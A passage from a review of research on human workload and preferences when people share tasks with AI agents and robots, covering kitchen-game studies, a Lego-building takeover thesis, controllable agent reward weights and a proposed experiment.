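When the robot steered and the person pressed, people reported a little less effort than when they did the whole job, but much more frustration. Mol and colleagues suggest that people had to keep reacting to a path they hadn't chosen. Mental demand didn't differ significantly between the four arrangements, because individual ratings varied so much.

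Someone who delivers every soup also depends on the agent's timing. If the agent loads pots at irregular intervals, delivering could be more frustrating than making whole soups, even if it takes less time. The total score on a questionnaire might not show this, since lower time pressure could offset the extra frustration.

People reported the least effort and frustration when the robot did the whole job and they only supervised. The researchers had programmed the robot to stray off the damaged area now and then, and people had to press a button to stop it. Each person did only five trials of about a minute and a half each, and Mol and colleagues note that supervising for longer could feel different. People also felt much less useful when supervising than when doing the job by hand.

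Showing people an agent's beliefs might make the agent easier to watch. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) displayed the agent's beliefs about its teammate's goals, but overall NASA-TLX workload scores didn't differ significantly with and without this information. Reading it apparently didn't add much work, but there is no sign that it saved people effort.

Researchers who study human teams count watching and talking as part of the work of helping. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey simulated two people supervising a group of robots. In their model, a conversation makes the current job take longer but raises the chance of correcting an error from *p* to *p* + *p′*. Talking is therefore worthwhile if the corrected errors matter more than the jobs left undone.

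Gao and colleagues also describe an earlier search-and-rescue study in which operators either shared control of all the robots or each controlled their own. Sharing made no significant difference to performance but slightly lowered workload. So being free to cover for a teammate can make work easier, at least when the teammate can do the same. An agent that never makes deliveries can't help a person who falls behind on them.

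### Taking over in the middle of a subtask

A person can easily fetch a dish that the agent has ignored, but if the agent has already started the subtask, the person may have to stop the agent first. Brenter's (2025) thesis from the Vienna University of Technology, *Evaluating the Impact of Human-to-Robot Communication Channels on Human-Robot Task Takeovers*, compared three ways of doing this.

Twenty people built small Lego designs with a robot arm. For each design, the person collected four bricks while the robot brought the fifth. In some rounds, a cue told the person to change to a different color, so they had to interrupt the robot and fetch the fifth brick themselves. Everyone tried all three ways of interrupting it and rated them on scales from 1 to 10:

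| How the person interrupts the robot | Fluency of the teamwork | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the brick, which a camera detects | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Pushes the robot arm | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Clicks a button on a screen | 6.6 | 4.1 |

Eighteen of the 20 people liked reaching for the brick best. Trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the three methods.

The comparison with the button isn't a fair test of buttons in general. In pilot sessions, people pressed the space bar with little effort as soon as the robot moved, so Brenter replaced it with an on-screen button and programmed the mouse pointer to drift away from it at random. The difference between reaching and pushing is more informative, although the robot needed a fairly hard push. Some people felt rude pushing it or worried about breaking it. Some waited for the arm to return to its resting position before they took the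 brick, so the handover took them extra time even after the robot had stopped.

The cue prompted these takeovers, rather than a failure by the robot, and the study measured fluency and liking but not workload. It still suggests that taking over a subtask involves more work than just doing it. In the fixed-demand example, interrupting the agent for 3 seconds on each of the 20 soups would add 60 seconds to the person's 200. People who find interrupting awkward enough may leave the subtask to the agent even though they could do it better.

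### Whether people mind the extra work

More work isn't necessarily unwelcome. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), who also ran the 20-round kitchen study, let people decide what their agent should concentrate on. They trained the agent with a reward that changed from game to game:

reward = soup points + ω₁ × own deliveries + ω₂ × own onions in the pot + ω₃ × own soups plated

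The agent received the three weights (the ω values) as input and learned to behave differently depending on them. A weight of 1 encouraged a behavior, 0 was neutral and −1 discouraged it. Before each round with the controllable version, people chose one setting for onions and another that covered both plating and delivering. In other rounds, they could see the settings but not change them, or couldn't see them at all.

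The 116 participants rated the agent after each round on a 21-point scale. With differences in score accounted for, people rated the controllable agent about 1.6 points more effective and 1.4 points more enjoyable than the agent with hidden settings. They also rated it 0.9 points more effective and 0.8 points more enjoyable than the agent with visible but fixed settings. When people could choose a partner for a final round, they mostly chose the controllable agent.

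In three of the five layouts, people tended to encourage one behavior and discourage the other, although another combination scored at least as well. They deliberately made the agent weak at one subtask and left that part of the work for themselves. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. Setting up the agent once before a round also takes much less directing than giving it 30 commands during the round. But people might feel differently about the same division of labor if the agent's weakness had left them no choice.

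In a target-catching game that Mayer and colleagues tested with 287 people, players preferred agents whose score was close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Neither the player's score nor the agent's score alone had a clear effect on which agent they chose.

One agent left the valuable targets to the person and went after the least valuable ones. When targets were scarce, people chose it over another agent 67 percent of the time, more often than they chose any other agent. When targets were plentiful, this fell to 44 percent, probably because the low-value targets were no longer worth catching. So people liked having a good share of the work left to them, as long as the agent did something useful with the rest.

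Neither study measured workload, and both used short games that people were paid to play. A person who enjoys delivering soup for a few minutes may not want to do it for a whole shift. The results suggest that people's preferences are a poor measure of workload, since someone may prefer the agent that leaves them more to do. Some of the Lego builders, for example, may have wanted their extra work.

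### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have varied which subtask an agent does badly and measured the workload of a human teammate who could take over that subtask. Studies that use the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire in kitchen games mostly compare whole agents, which differ in many ways at once. In *NestRL*, people filled in the questionnaire after each set of five rounds, but they couldn't take over the agent's part.

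The closest experiment used a remotely operated robot. *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Krishnan and Li, 2023) compared two ways of dividing the work. In one, the person made the large movements and the robot made the precise ones. In the other, the robot made both, and the person had to detect and correct its errors. When the robot was reliable, the second arrangement led to a lower workload and better performance, but also less engagement.

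In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues varied the type and frequency of the robot's errors. Both significantly affected workload and performance, but only partly affected how much people liked and used the robot's help. People may therefore keep using an agent even when its mistakes change how hard they have to work. However, the participants were operating the robot, not sharing a task with a teammate that chose its own subtasks. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) also varied a robot's reliability and measured workload, but their participants were observers.

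There is also some evidence that people do more when their teammate is an AI system. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) studied teams in which separate pilots controlled yaw (turning left or right) and pitch (tilting up or down). The human pilots made more control movements with an AI teammate than in all-human teams, although the AI system made about as many as a person would. Teams with an AI teammate also performed worse. The paper suggests that people were trying to make up for what they saw as the AI system's shortcomings, but the experiment didn't vary those shortcomings.

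Researchers could test this directly with agents built using the method from *Controllable Complementarity*. One agent would avoid delivering, another would avoid loading, and a third would do both tasks. Every team would receive the same 20 orders. Researchers could then record working time, switches and where people look, and collect NASA-TLX ratings after each game. They would have to check that the agents followed their settings. To also measure the work of directing an agent, they would need to add a way for people to send it commands.
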